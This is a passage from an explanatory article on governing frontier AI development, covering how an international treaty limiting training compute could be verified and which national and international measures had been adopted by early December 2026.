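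For such an agreement to last, each side must be able to check that the other is keeping it. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even a nearly complete count of chips may not be enough. If a treaty limited each training run to 50,000 chips and inspectors accounted for 95% of a country's two million, the missing 100,000 could carry out a run twice as large as the treaty allows. Cheating also becomes easier as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given model halves every year, after two years 25,000 chips can do what once took 100,000.

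Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification, which would use technology in or around chips to show what the chips are doing, ideally without revealing a company's methods. The employees' letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of the whole field, and many of its signatories would know if such tools existed. The 22 leaders asked members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches agreed thresholds. Such an institution could organise inspections, but it would still need verification technology, and the United States and China would have to let inspectors in.

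These obstacles are a good reason not to rely on a treaty yet. They are a weaker objection to national laws, since a government can inspect companies on its own territory without another country's permission. Starting with national inspections would also show which checks work before any country has to rely on them for its security.

### What had been adopted by early December 2026

Congress had not enacted Amodei's plan, and OpenAI's limits were still a proposal. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. On 30 November, Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) described AI legislation in the United States as largely stalled. The next day, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met a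 chilly reception outside Anthropic. The European and Californian laws already in force do not require developers to wait before using a new model to build the next one.

Companies and governments had taken some smaller steps. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company and was trying out a much shorter wait. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar evaluators across the industry, and that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either country could use a hotline to warn the other of an accident, but not to verify that the other was keeping a promise. In November several governments affirmed a "common responsibility" for safe and secure AI in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published.

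Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton reports that their leaders have joined the calls for a bill. To become law, the bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.
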